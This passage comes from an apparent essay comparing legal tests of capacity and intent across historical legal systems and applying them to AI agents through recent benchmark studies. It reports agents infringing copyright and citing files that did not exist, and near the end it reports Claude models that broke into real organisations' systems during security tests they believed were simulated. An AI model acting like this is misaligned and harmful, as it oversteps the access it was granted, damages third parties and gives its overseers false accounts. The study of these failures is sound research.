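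The Qing cases that Jing collects are more direct evidence, though they come from a thousand years later. In 1779 the Qianlong emperor considered the case of Liu Mizi, a nine-year-old who had hit another nine-year-old in a quarrel over beans. The other boy fell and died. Because the boys were the same age, the emperor saw no weaker party to pity and refused to reduce the sentence. Under the rule that followed, a child of ten or under who killed someone in a fight could petition for clemency only if the victim was at least four years older. When a boy killed a blind man who had bullied him, officials refused clemency because they considered the blind man more pitiable.

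Children who planned a murder got no leniency for their age, so the law evidently assumed they understood what they were doing. Shen Jiaben, who drafted China's modern criminal code in the 1900s, thought even four- and five-year-olds know killing is wrong. The exemption for children of seven and under fits Jing's theory less well, because it applied regardless of the victim.

The Tang household registers used other ages for public duties, with people beginning to owe taxes and labour at sixteen and becoming full adults at twenty-one. The rules on rebellion ignored capacity almost entirely. MacCormack describes how the state strangled a rebel's sons aged sixteen or older and enslaved the younger ones, although none had done anything.

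### Ages and insight in German law

In German law, every human being can hold rights from birth. Under sections 104 and 105 of the Civil Code, a contract is void if it is made by a child under seven or by an adult whose mental disorder lastingly prevents free decisions. Minors from seven to seventeen have limited capacity under section 106. They need a parent's consent unless the transaction brings them only a legal advantage, a rule close to the Hanafi class of purely beneficial acts. A twelve-year-old can accept a gift of money without consent but needs consent to buy a bicycle, even at half price, because the purchase creates a duty to pay. Purchases made with pocket money are an exception.

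Liability for compensation has separate age limits. Under section 828, a child under seven is not liable for damage. Children between seven and nine are also exempt for accidents with cars and trains unless they acted on purpose, since children of that age misjudge speed and distance. Otherwise, a minor is liable unless he lacked the insight to recognise his responsibility when he acted. If the exemption would leave a victim without compensation, section 829 allows a court to make a wealthy child or mentally ill adult pay as far as fairness requires, even though the law does not hold them responsible.

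In Germany, criminal responsibility starts at fourteen. Before eighteen, young people are responsible only if the court finds that they were mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. Section 20 of the Criminal Code applies a similar test to adults. A person acts without guilt if a serious mental disorder left them unable to recognise that the act was wrong or to act on that recognition. If they remain dangerous, a court can still send them to a psychiatric hospital.

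### Four English tests

At common law no child under seven could commit a crime. From seven to fourteen the law presumed that a child was *doli incapax*, incapable of wrongful intent, and the prosecution had to prove that he knew his act was seriously wrong rather than just naughty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone describes two boys, aged nine and ten, who had killed their companions. One had hidden himself and the other had hidden the body, and the courts took this as proof that they knew they had done wrong. The ten-year-old was hanged. Parliament later raised the minimum age to ten, and in 1998 it abolished the presumption for children aged ten and over. An English ten-year-old now has less protection than a medieval one, because the prosecution no longer has to prove that he knew his act was seriously wrong.

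The insanity rules date from 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of murdering the prime minister's secretary. The accused must prove that a disease of the mind caused a defect of reason, so that he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. Unlike the German test, this one does not excuse a person who knows that an act is wrong but cannot stop himself.

In the *Gillick* case of 1985, a mother objected to official guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under sixteen without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her by three to two, holding that a child can consent to treatment once she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. The same girl may therefore be competent to consent to a vaccination but not to heart surgery. Later judges allowed courts to override a competent child's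 refusal, though her consent is still enough for treatment to go ahead.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people aged sixteen and over in England and Wales. It presumes capacity, requires practical help before anyone concludes that a person lacks it, and does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

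A 1993 case shows how such a test can protect someone. A patient with schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, had a gangrenous foot and refused to let surgeons amputate it. He believed that he had been a world-famous doctor, but the judge found that he understood the risk of dying, and forbade the amputation without his consent.

Who must pay compensation is a separate question. English courts compare a child accused of negligence with an ordinary child of the same age, but they make no such allowance for mentally ill adults. In 2015 the Court of Appeal held that a man with schizophrenia was negligent when he set himself on fire and burned the nephew who tried to save him. The man had died, and the household insurance could pay the damages.

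| Tradition | Capacity and test | Duties and dealings | Compensation | Punishment | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman | Understanding, by age and individual judgment; slaves excluded by status | Older child can gain alone, needs guardian for burdens | Infants and the insane owe nothing | None for infants and the insane; slaves punished | Guardian; bad bargains undone until 25 |
| Jewish | Understanding, mostly by category | Generally none; young children may buy small goods | Never owed | None | Whoever injures them pays |
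| Tang and Qing | Weakness, by age and disability | Separate ages for tax and labour | Receiver of stolen goods repays | Waived, referred to the emperor or replaced by payment | Instigator punished instead |
| German | Insight and control, by age and individual test | Void under 7; consent usually needed until 18 | None under 7, then by insight; fairness can override | None under 14, then by maturity | Parents, or a court-appointed representative |
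| English | Understanding and weighing, by age, illness or decision | Most contracts do not bind minors | Children by age; mentally ill adults in full | None under 10; special verdict for insanity | Help first, then decisions in the person's best interests |

### What each kind of test gets wrong

An age limit is easy to apply and leaves little room for prejudice, but it misclassifies individuals near the line. Qing officials worried that a single day could decide whether a child lived. Jing thinks they avoided this by counting calendar years, so that everyone became a year older at New Year. But that only moves the problem to New Year's Day, and it also made ages very imprecise. Du Qi, who pushed a playmate off a hillside in 1805, counted as seven and went free, although by modern reckoning he was five or six.

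A test based on diagnosis wrongly treats everyone with a condition alike. The ancient rabbis often could not tell what a deaf person understood, and they attributed this to a defect in the deaf person's mind. English courts made a different mistake with Patrick Sullivan, who kicked a man during an epileptic seizure. The trial judge ruled that Sullivan's only defence was insanity, so Sullivan pleaded guilty to assault to avoid that label. The House of Lords later upheld the ruling and classed epilepsy as a disease of the mind.

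Testing each decision separately avoids both errors, but the result depends on the assessor. A doctor is more likely to question the capacity of a patient who refuses treatment than of one who accepts it. Someone who talks well may pass without understanding much, and a frightened person may fail. AI agents have no age that tracks their abilities and no medical diagnosis, so only this one of the three tests could apply to them fairly directly, and its results would also depend on the assessor.

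### The disability convention's objection

Some disability rights advocates think the law should not test adults' capacity at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this as a ban on denying people legal capacity because of their diagnosis, bad choices or poor decision-making skills. This interpretation would rule out the Mental Capacity Act's test.

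The committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills. Those skills vary between people and with circumstances, but everyone has legal capacity "simply by virtue of being human". The committee also insists that holding rights cannot be separated from exercising them, and so rejects the distinction underlying the French and Islamic schemes. On this view, a state that lets a woman own a house but ignores her decision to sell it has denied her equality before the law.

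The committee objects to functional tests for two reasons. States apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, although many other people make decisions they barely understand. The tests also rely on an assessor being able to judge accurately the inner workings of someone's mind, and anyone who fails loses a basic right. The committee wants states to provide support instead, such as plain-language documents, a trusted helper or a plan the person made in advance. If nobody can find out what an adult wants even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for her. Peru moved a long way in this direction in 2018, when it largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults.

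Defenders of functional tests answer partly from the treaty's text. Article 12 requires safeguards to keep measures affecting the exercise of legal capacity proportionate, short and open to regular review. These conditions are easier to explain if states may sometimes restrict someone's capacity. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow decisions on another person's behalf. The committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind states.

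The defenders' practical argument is stronger. Suppose a man delirious with an infection pulls out his drip and tells the nurses to go away. A nurse who puts it back may say she is following his real will, since he came to hospital to get better. But she has to decide that what he is saying now does not express his will, and her reasons will be that he does not understand where he is or what the drip does. She has assessed his capacity without calling it that, and without the procedures that would let him challenge her. Some defenders accept the complaint about discrimination and would apply the same test to everyone by dropping the requirement of an impaired mind or brain. That would not satisfy the committee, which rejects even "actual deficits in mental capacity" as a ground for denying legal capacity.

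The objection would also change who is punished. In 2009 the UN human rights office concluded that recognising disabled people's legal capacity means abolishing the insanity defence and relying on the ordinary rules about intent. M'Naghten believed that the Tories were persecuting him, but he intended to shoot, so under the ordinary rules he would probably have been convicted of murder. Defenders of the tests think this punishes people for being ill, and here they seem right. The committee's case for offering people support before testing them is much stronger than its case for never testing them.

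The argument from equality rests on being human, so it gives an AI agent no claim to legal capacity. The doubt about seeing into a mind still applies to AI agents, because it does not depend on whose mind it is. A doctor can at least assume that a patient's words and understanding are connected in roughly the way her own are, but someone assessing an AI agent would have to establish that first.

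## Do AI agents understand rules and respond to reasons?

Almost every scheme so far requires a person to understand a rule and to be able to act on it. The Hanafi jurists called the first ability reason, and section 20 of the German Criminal Code tests for both. Philosophers have described the two abilities in more detail than lawyers have, and computer scientists have recently run experiments that bear on them. Hardly any of these experiments were meant to test the philosophers' conditions, so matching the results to the theory takes some work.

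### Seeing a reason and acting on it

The best-known account of reasons-responsiveness comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have handled different reasons. Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons for acting, with reactivity, the ability to act on those reasons.

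It would be too strict to hold a person responsible only if she would recognise every sufficient reason to act differently and always act on it. By that standard, a student who knows she ought to revise but goes to a party would not be responsible for failing her exam, yet people who know better are the ones we blame most readily. Requiring only that a person would recognise and act on one possible reason seems too weak. A man who attacks strangers, and would stop only if one of them wore a green hat, would then count as responsible, although he seems deranged.

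Fischer and Ravizza settle on a moderate standard that requires more receptivity than reactivity. For receptivity, the reasons a person would recognise must form a pattern that other people can understand, and must include some moral reasons. Someone who would count a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a drug, but not a price of $2,000, fails the first requirement. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They argue that if a process can lead someone to act on one such reason, it can lead them to act on any.

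Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's theory with the case of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He misses his daughter's wedding next door. Because he would react to a fire, he is reactive enough to blame under the theory, which seems harsh. The objection matters for machines too, because almost any AI agent will act on some reason or other. If the bar for reactivity is that low, accountability depends mostly on receptivity. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process that produces the action to be the agent's own, which raises questions about control.

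### Wolf's condition

Susan Wolf argued in a 1987 essay that a person could be intelligent and self-controlled, act on values they fully endorse, and still not be fully responsible. Her example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and, like him, has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. JoJo acts on his own desires and, on reflection, approves of them. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong, so Wolf concludes that he is not fully responsible.

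Susan Wolf requires an agent to be able to recognise right and wrong and to correct itself accordingly. She called this ability sanity, with the M'Naghten rules in mind. Her requirement is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity, which requires a person to recognise some moral reasons but not to get morality broadly right.

Wolf did not object to JoJo's values coming from someone else, since nobody chooses their deepest values from nothing. On her view, an AI agent would fail if its training left it unable to notice that some of its values were bad, but not merely because its values came from a developer.

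### A test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that we can apply such accounts directly to AI systems. It is unclear how to identify the process inside a neural network that produced an action, or how to tell whether that process is sensitive to reasons. Attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal states have also gone badly, and some methods stopped working when researchers merely negated the sentences. He therefore wants a condition that a tester can check by observing behaviour.

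He proposes that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norm. Commitment differs from obedience, since a person can break a norm and still be committed to it, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better. He argues that the sign of commitment is meta-reflection, the capacity to change strategy when one's limits change, so as to keep performing as well as they allow. These limits can include memory, time, hunger or misleading information.

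To test how committed a system is to a goal, such as obeying traffic laws, a tester first records how well the system achieves it. She then makes the goal harder or easier to achieve and checks whether the system switches to the best strategy available. With a language model, she can usually do this by changing the prompt. The conditions under which performance breaks down show how strong the commitment is. For example, one vegan eats meat whenever a restaurant offers nothing else, while another holds out until she is starving on a desert island. A system is less committed than another if it breaks down under all the conditions that defeat the other, and others too. If each breaks down under conditions that the other withstands, the test does not rank them.

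By this measure, Fleig-Goldstein finds that language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and agree when a user insisted on 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. But image generators asked for a room with no elephant often drew one, apologised, and drew another.

An agent that fails to respond to a rule can still be accountable. In Fleig-Goldstein's example, a driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse, one who misses it because she is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who is repeatedly drunk should lose her licence. The difference depends largely on whether the driver could reasonably have overcome what went wrong. Nobody has classified AI systems' failures in this way, and those failures are often unlike ours.

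The proposal is useful because it separates failures that respond to correction from failures that don't. It is less convincing as a sufficient condition for accountability. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster which orders its own bread online when the bread box is empty would be weakly committed to making toast. He also accepts that a system which recycles only to win people's trust, so that it can deceive them later, is committed to recycling. That might be enough for a legal duty to recycle, but it would not satisfy Wolf, because JoJo could easily pass a test of meta-reflection toward his father's values.

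### Moral performance and moral competence

In a February 2026 *Nature* article, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They named three obstacles to measuring moral competence, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity.

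The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Models have been trained on most of the published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory. Haas and colleagues want new cases designed to expose this, including one about artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. They also want testers to reword the same case repeatedly, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

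Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a choice, and their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when it learns about the party. It should not change its answer because the day is Tuesday rather than Monday. Moral pluralism is the problem that standards differ across cultures and areas of life, so a test for a model used worldwide cannot assume a single set of correct answers.

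Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Some writers use a stronger sense of moral competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes as also including motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of capacity, because the stronger one already includes the responsibility that a test of capacity is supposed to help decide.

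### Noticing what matters

A person who reasons well about a problem once someone has explained it may still fail to notice it in ordinary life. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested for this with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published dilemmas, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none did significantly worse than people on any measure.

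The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that contained no morally loaded language and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. This time three models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well. All six were still about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

The gap was modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. Their estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model, implies that assessors would prefer its list of relevant facts to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. Kilov and colleagues had also picked the best human answer for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that philosophers have no special skill at this, or that the assessors were not very good at recognising it.

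Few other researchers had studied the question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a standard of correctness. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent, and only three checked whether it could tell that it needed more information. By their count, just one paper gave a model a raw stream of events and left it to work out which ones mattered morally, as an agent with access to someone's email would have to do.

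Newer results are more favourable. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalysed a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes. Models' free-form answers to the dilemmas covered only some of the points in these schemes. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write marking schemes themselves. On 100 cases, the schemes by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. Models in general also raised many points the philosophers had missed.

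This is good evidence that the models know the relevant considerations. But a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 86.2 per cent on the same task, ahead of Gemini, although its free answers covered only 53.5 per cent of the points, compared with 71.9 per cent for Gemini's. If a small model can list considerations as well as a large one, listing them is probably the easy part. The dilemmas were also neatly written up, so the result does not show whether models would notice these considerations in situations that had not been written up for them.

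Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they gave five models pairs of short stories, each describing a different kind of wrong, such as cruelty or disloyalty, and had them choose the worse one. A model that treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than desecration, should also treat cruelty as worse than desecration. Each model faced 12 sets of these choices, making 60 sets in all. In 36 sets the model's leanings fitted some ranking, but in only eight of those did it give the choice that fitted the ranking at least 90 per cent probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight.

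Worse, swapping which story came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons, even though the order is not a good reason to answer differently. But people also show order effects in moral choices. Wasson and colleagues also had the models answer immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning that agents normally use, so the study is mostly evidence about snap judgments.

### Keeping the law on ordinary tasks

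The only task in these experiments was to think about ethics, whereas an agent at work has a job to finish and the law is one consideration among many. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on innocent-looking requests set in imaginary European organisations. The 600 requests, expanded from 60 written by people, covered six areas, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. Each could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully. The researchers compared the settings each model chose for its tool calls with a checklist based on EU legislation.

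The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of cases and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws, along with an instruction to comply, made very little difference. These figures are rough because they exclude every trial in which a model never used the necessary tool, which left only about 30 per cent of trials in one area.

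*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, July 2026) is a narrower and more informative test. Agents had to choose a picture for a website, an item of merchandise or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were free to use, and half belonged to a commercial photo library. The two kinds looked alike, so an agent could tell them apart only by opening a small file with the copyright notice. Every task had a lawful solution. The researchers tested 11 models and 176 people with four versions of the request. The table gives the lowest and highest infringement rates across models and tasks.

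| Request | Seven proprietary models | Four downloadable models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Reminder to respect copyright | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| User is in a hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| User is in a hurry and says not to worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Picking pictures at random would infringe about half the time, so without a reminder neither the agents nor the people were far above chance. Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 infringements by three of the models. In about 45, the agent never opened the copyright file. In about 25, it opened the file but assumed that the user already had a licence, or lost track of which pictures it had rejected. The agent recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about ten. The rest were mixed, and included cases where the agent referred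 to files that did not exist.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, most of these were failures of receptivity. The agents mostly failed to look or misread what they saw, and they rarely disregarded a known rule openly. That would also explain why a short reminder helped so much here while whole statutes did little in the EU test. The reminder told the agent what to check, and the copyright notice was enough to answer the question. A model given a statute still has to work out which detail of the task the statute applies to. This explanation is tentative because Lichkovski and colleagues tested statutes with only one model.

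The newest model in either test came out in December 2025, and current models are much more capable. They may also be more law-abiding, but improvement in the copyright test was slow. Averaged over all four requests, OpenAI's rate fell only from 36.2 per cent with GPT-4o to 30.6 per cent with GPT-5.2, about a year and a half later.

Both tests always offered a lawful option, so obeying the law required little sacrifice. A better test of reactivity would put the rule and the task in conflict. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that is built on this conflict and tracks an agent's whole course of action instead of only the result.

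### Judging people responsible without acting on it

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) seems at first to show a plain failure of reactivity. The researchers tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. In one version, people rated that patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 out of 5, and the models rated it at 4.43. When asked in another version who should get the kidney, about 68 per cent of people chose the patient who had not harmed himself. Models that reasoned first chose him 9 per cent of the time, and the others 25 per cent. The models mostly chose to decide at random.

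The models' explanations suggest that they deliberately set the patient's responsibility aside. They usually wrote that the patient was responsible but that it would be unfair to let this decide who gets treated. They rated the unfairness of allocation by behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, while people rated it at 3.9. Reasoning made most models attribute more responsibility to the patient but did not make them more likely to act on it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models were following a competing principle of fairness, which seems right. Plenty of doctors would agree with the models. Someone who judges that a patient is to blame and treats him anyway has still responded to a reason, though a different one from the reason the majority acted on.

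The same study offers some evidence of the models' receptivity to reasons, because they gave more weight than people did to unavoidable ignorance, a familiar excuse in ethics. When the story said that the patient could not easily have known about the health risks, the models held him much less responsible, while people's ratings barely changed.

Older models' judgments sometimes did not follow the principles they endorsed. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

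### Lack of capacity or bad conduct?

A human designer who sees the copyright notice and uses the picture anyway is an ordinary case for blame, because she understood the rule and broke it. Nobody would conclude that she lacked capacity. By Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, the same is true of an agent if the same process would have led it to comply for some sufficient reason. A reminder gave the copyright agents such a reason, and it cut their infringements by half or more with the same pictures and tools. Their record without the reminder is therefore evidence of how they behave, but only weak evidence that they lack capacity.

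Failing to look is also usually a matter of conduct. A person who never checks the licence is careless, and the law can hold her accountable because she could have checked. By that standard, an agent that can open the file but doesn't is about as careless as the people in the study.

A failure is different when it persists after someone has pointed out the reason, as with the elephants. People given the reminder almost stopped infringing, but even the best agents still infringed about one time in ten. If an agent rejects a picture and later uses it because it has lost track, the failure is closer to forgetfulness than to defiance, and the Hanafi jurists listed forgetfulness among the impediments. Judgments that change with the order of two stories also count against capacity, since no reason explains the change. Better memory or more time to reason might fix either problem, so a finding of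 incapacity would apply to a particular agent on a particular kind of task and might not hold for the next version.

The reminder came from the user, so an agent that obeyed it may have been responding to what the user wanted rather than to the law. The downloadable models fit that reading, because they infringed most when the user did not care about licences. The proprietary models fit it less well. They infringed less when told not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned them, while people infringed more. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mere mention of licences may have brought copyright to the models' attention. If so, those models followed the law even though the user had told them not to worry about it, which is the closest any agent in these tests came to treating a law as a reason in its own right. Wolf would still ask whether they could see what is wrong with taking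 a photographer's work without paying, and the tests cannot show that because they only record which picture an agent picks.

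## Do AI agents act with intent and control?

Volition is the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Assessing it in an AI agent means asking whether the agent controlled what it did and what it had in mind at the time, because both matter to fault in criminal law. A person who had no control over her body is normally not at fault, and different states of mind count as different degrees of fault. For example, a designer who uses a photograph without paying may have decided to take it, used it knowing it might not be free, or never thought about licences.

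### What the criminal law asks for

Criminal liability normally starts with a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines an act as a bodily movement. It does not count reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or conduct under hypnosis as voluntary. Under a literal reading of the Code's definition, a program without a body cannot act, but a legislature could easily change the definition.

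The Code then grades the person's state of mind:

| Grade | State of mind | Example: a man demolishes a shed and kills someone sleeping inside |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | He does it to kill the sleeper |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result, wanted or not | He wants to clear the land and knows the sleeper is there |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | He hears a cough and carries on |
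| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | It never occurs to him to look |

Every grade of criminal fault except negligence depends on what the person actually wanted or believed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists lack of intent, knowledge, capacity, and legal personhood among the traditional reasons why an AI agent cannot be responsible for a crime.

But courts cannot see intent in people either, so they infer it from what people do. American courts have even combined what several employees knew and wanted, and treated the result as their company's state of mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, using a system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for a guilty mind. The purpose is to trace fault to the developer and the company using the system, so the proposal does not require the system itself to be guilty.

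### Would the agent still have acted?

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. If someone acts in order to bring about an outcome, and the outcome is going to happen anyway, she no longer has a reason to act. In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome if, for some alternative *b*,

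EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with the outcome fixed as *a* would have left it)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by their probability.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis can't get an inheritance while Rufus is alive, so Rufus's death is worth 100 units to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If Louis thinks the chance of jail is 20 per cent, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60 units to him.

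| Situation | Plant the bomb | Do nothing | Does Louis still plant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 60 | 0 | Yes |
| Rufus will die anyway | 60 | 100 | No |
| Sibella will die anyway | 60 | 0 | Yes |

Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. Now suppose he wants both dead and values each death at 50. If only one death is certain to happen anyway, doing nothing is worth 50 and he still plants the bomb. If both are certain, doing nothing is worth 100 and he stays at home. Neither death alone explains his action, so the full definition counts as intended all the outcomes in the smallest set that would remove his reason to act if they were certain to happen anyway.

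The test detects purpose but not knowledge. Louis is sure that Sibella will die, and under the Model Penal Code, killing someone knowingly is murder, just as killing them purposely is. A court using the test would still have to determine separately what he foresaw.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition and added a version that does not require knowing the agent's utilities. The tester changes the situation so that the outcome is already secured, then checks whether the agent's behavior changes. In their trial with GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

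In another flawed trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have helped the model recognize what the text was or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the tester had changed more than the outcome.

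The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat that turns off the heating once the sun has warmed the room would count as intending to warm the room. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) analyses an agent's behaviour without modelling its beliefs, and rightly claims to find only evidence of intention. That may be enough to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally, as the paper proposes, but it would be weak support for blaming the agent.

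### Sampling and choosing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. An agent given the same request twice may therefore delete a file on one run and leave it alone on the next.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that nothing in this process is a choice. He holds that only an agent that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible, and that this requires the agent to regard its actions as its own and to have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. When a thermometer shows 22°C, the reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models also have meaning only because people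 interpret them, and that the models do not own these outputs as commitments.

Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choice, but it does not rule choice out either. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to rob a shop is responsible for the robbery, because he made it one of the options. An operator can also turn the randomness off by always taking the most probable token. This would not affect Keshet's argument, which, despite the title, depends on the claims about meaning and ownership.

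Functionalists would reject the claim about meaning because they define a mental state by what it does. For them, the belief that it is raining is, roughly, whatever state is caused by rain and makes people take umbrellas. Keshet replies that behaving like a thinker does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. A functionalist will say that playing the right role is all that meaning something to a system involves, so the reply assumes what it needs to prove. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a functionalist view by comparing artificial agents with groups. If a company can have intentions because its internal states function as intentions, many artificial agents seem to have them already.

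Compatibilists think that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as the process that produced it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. This is the weakest part of his case, because a process can be statistical at one level of description and responsive to reasons at another. People act for reasons, even though their brains can be described entirely in terms of cells and chemistry. The copyright agents infringed much less often after a reminder, which is at least some evidence that they responded to a reason. Keshet also writes that models sample only after training. This is no longer true of most agents, because developers now train them by sampling their attempts at tasks and rewarding the ones that succeed.

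Keshet's point about ownership is harder to answer. In one conversation a model may produce arguments for keeping promises, and in another, arguments for breaking them, without ever having to reconcile the two. Even if Keshet is right, his conclusion concerns moral responsibility, not legal duties or compensation.

### Motives that someone else installed

If an AI agent has motives, they may belong to whoever put them there. Gudmunsen argues that designed agents generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous, though he allows that some kinds of design might produce exceptions.

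A story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who also devised the agoraphobia case, shows why the objection is strong. A goddess called Diana assembles a human embryo atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks about whether to perform the act, and does so. Many readers feel that the act is really Diana's.

One reply is that parents install motives too. They teach their children to be honest, thrifty or devout, and we still regard an honest adult's honesty as her own. Criminal courts do not accept a bad upbringing as a defence, although it may reduce the sentence. Some philosophers conclude that if a person endorses a motive now, its history is irrelevant. Others think that history matters, and that upbringing differs from design because parents have limited control and children can question what they are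 taught as they grow up.

Developers have much more control than parents. They can write down the character they want, test the result and train the model again, but they do not always get what they want. After the incidents described below, Anthropic searched one model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. Nobody chose that trait, so no one played Diana's role. This weakens the objection, but it does not show that the trait belonged to the model, because an accidental trait may belong to nobody. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to make artificial moral agents is to let them evolve, and rewarding a model for whatever succeeds is in some ways closer to breeding than to engineering. Current training may therefore fall partly outside his objection.

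### Attacks in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

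This looks like a mistake of fact, as when a hunter shoots a man he mistakes for an animal. If a model honestly believed its victims were fictional, it did not attack real ones purposely or knowingly. It could still have been reckless if it realised it might be wrong, or negligent if it should have realised. Anthropic studied three of the cases in depth, and they lead to different conclusions.

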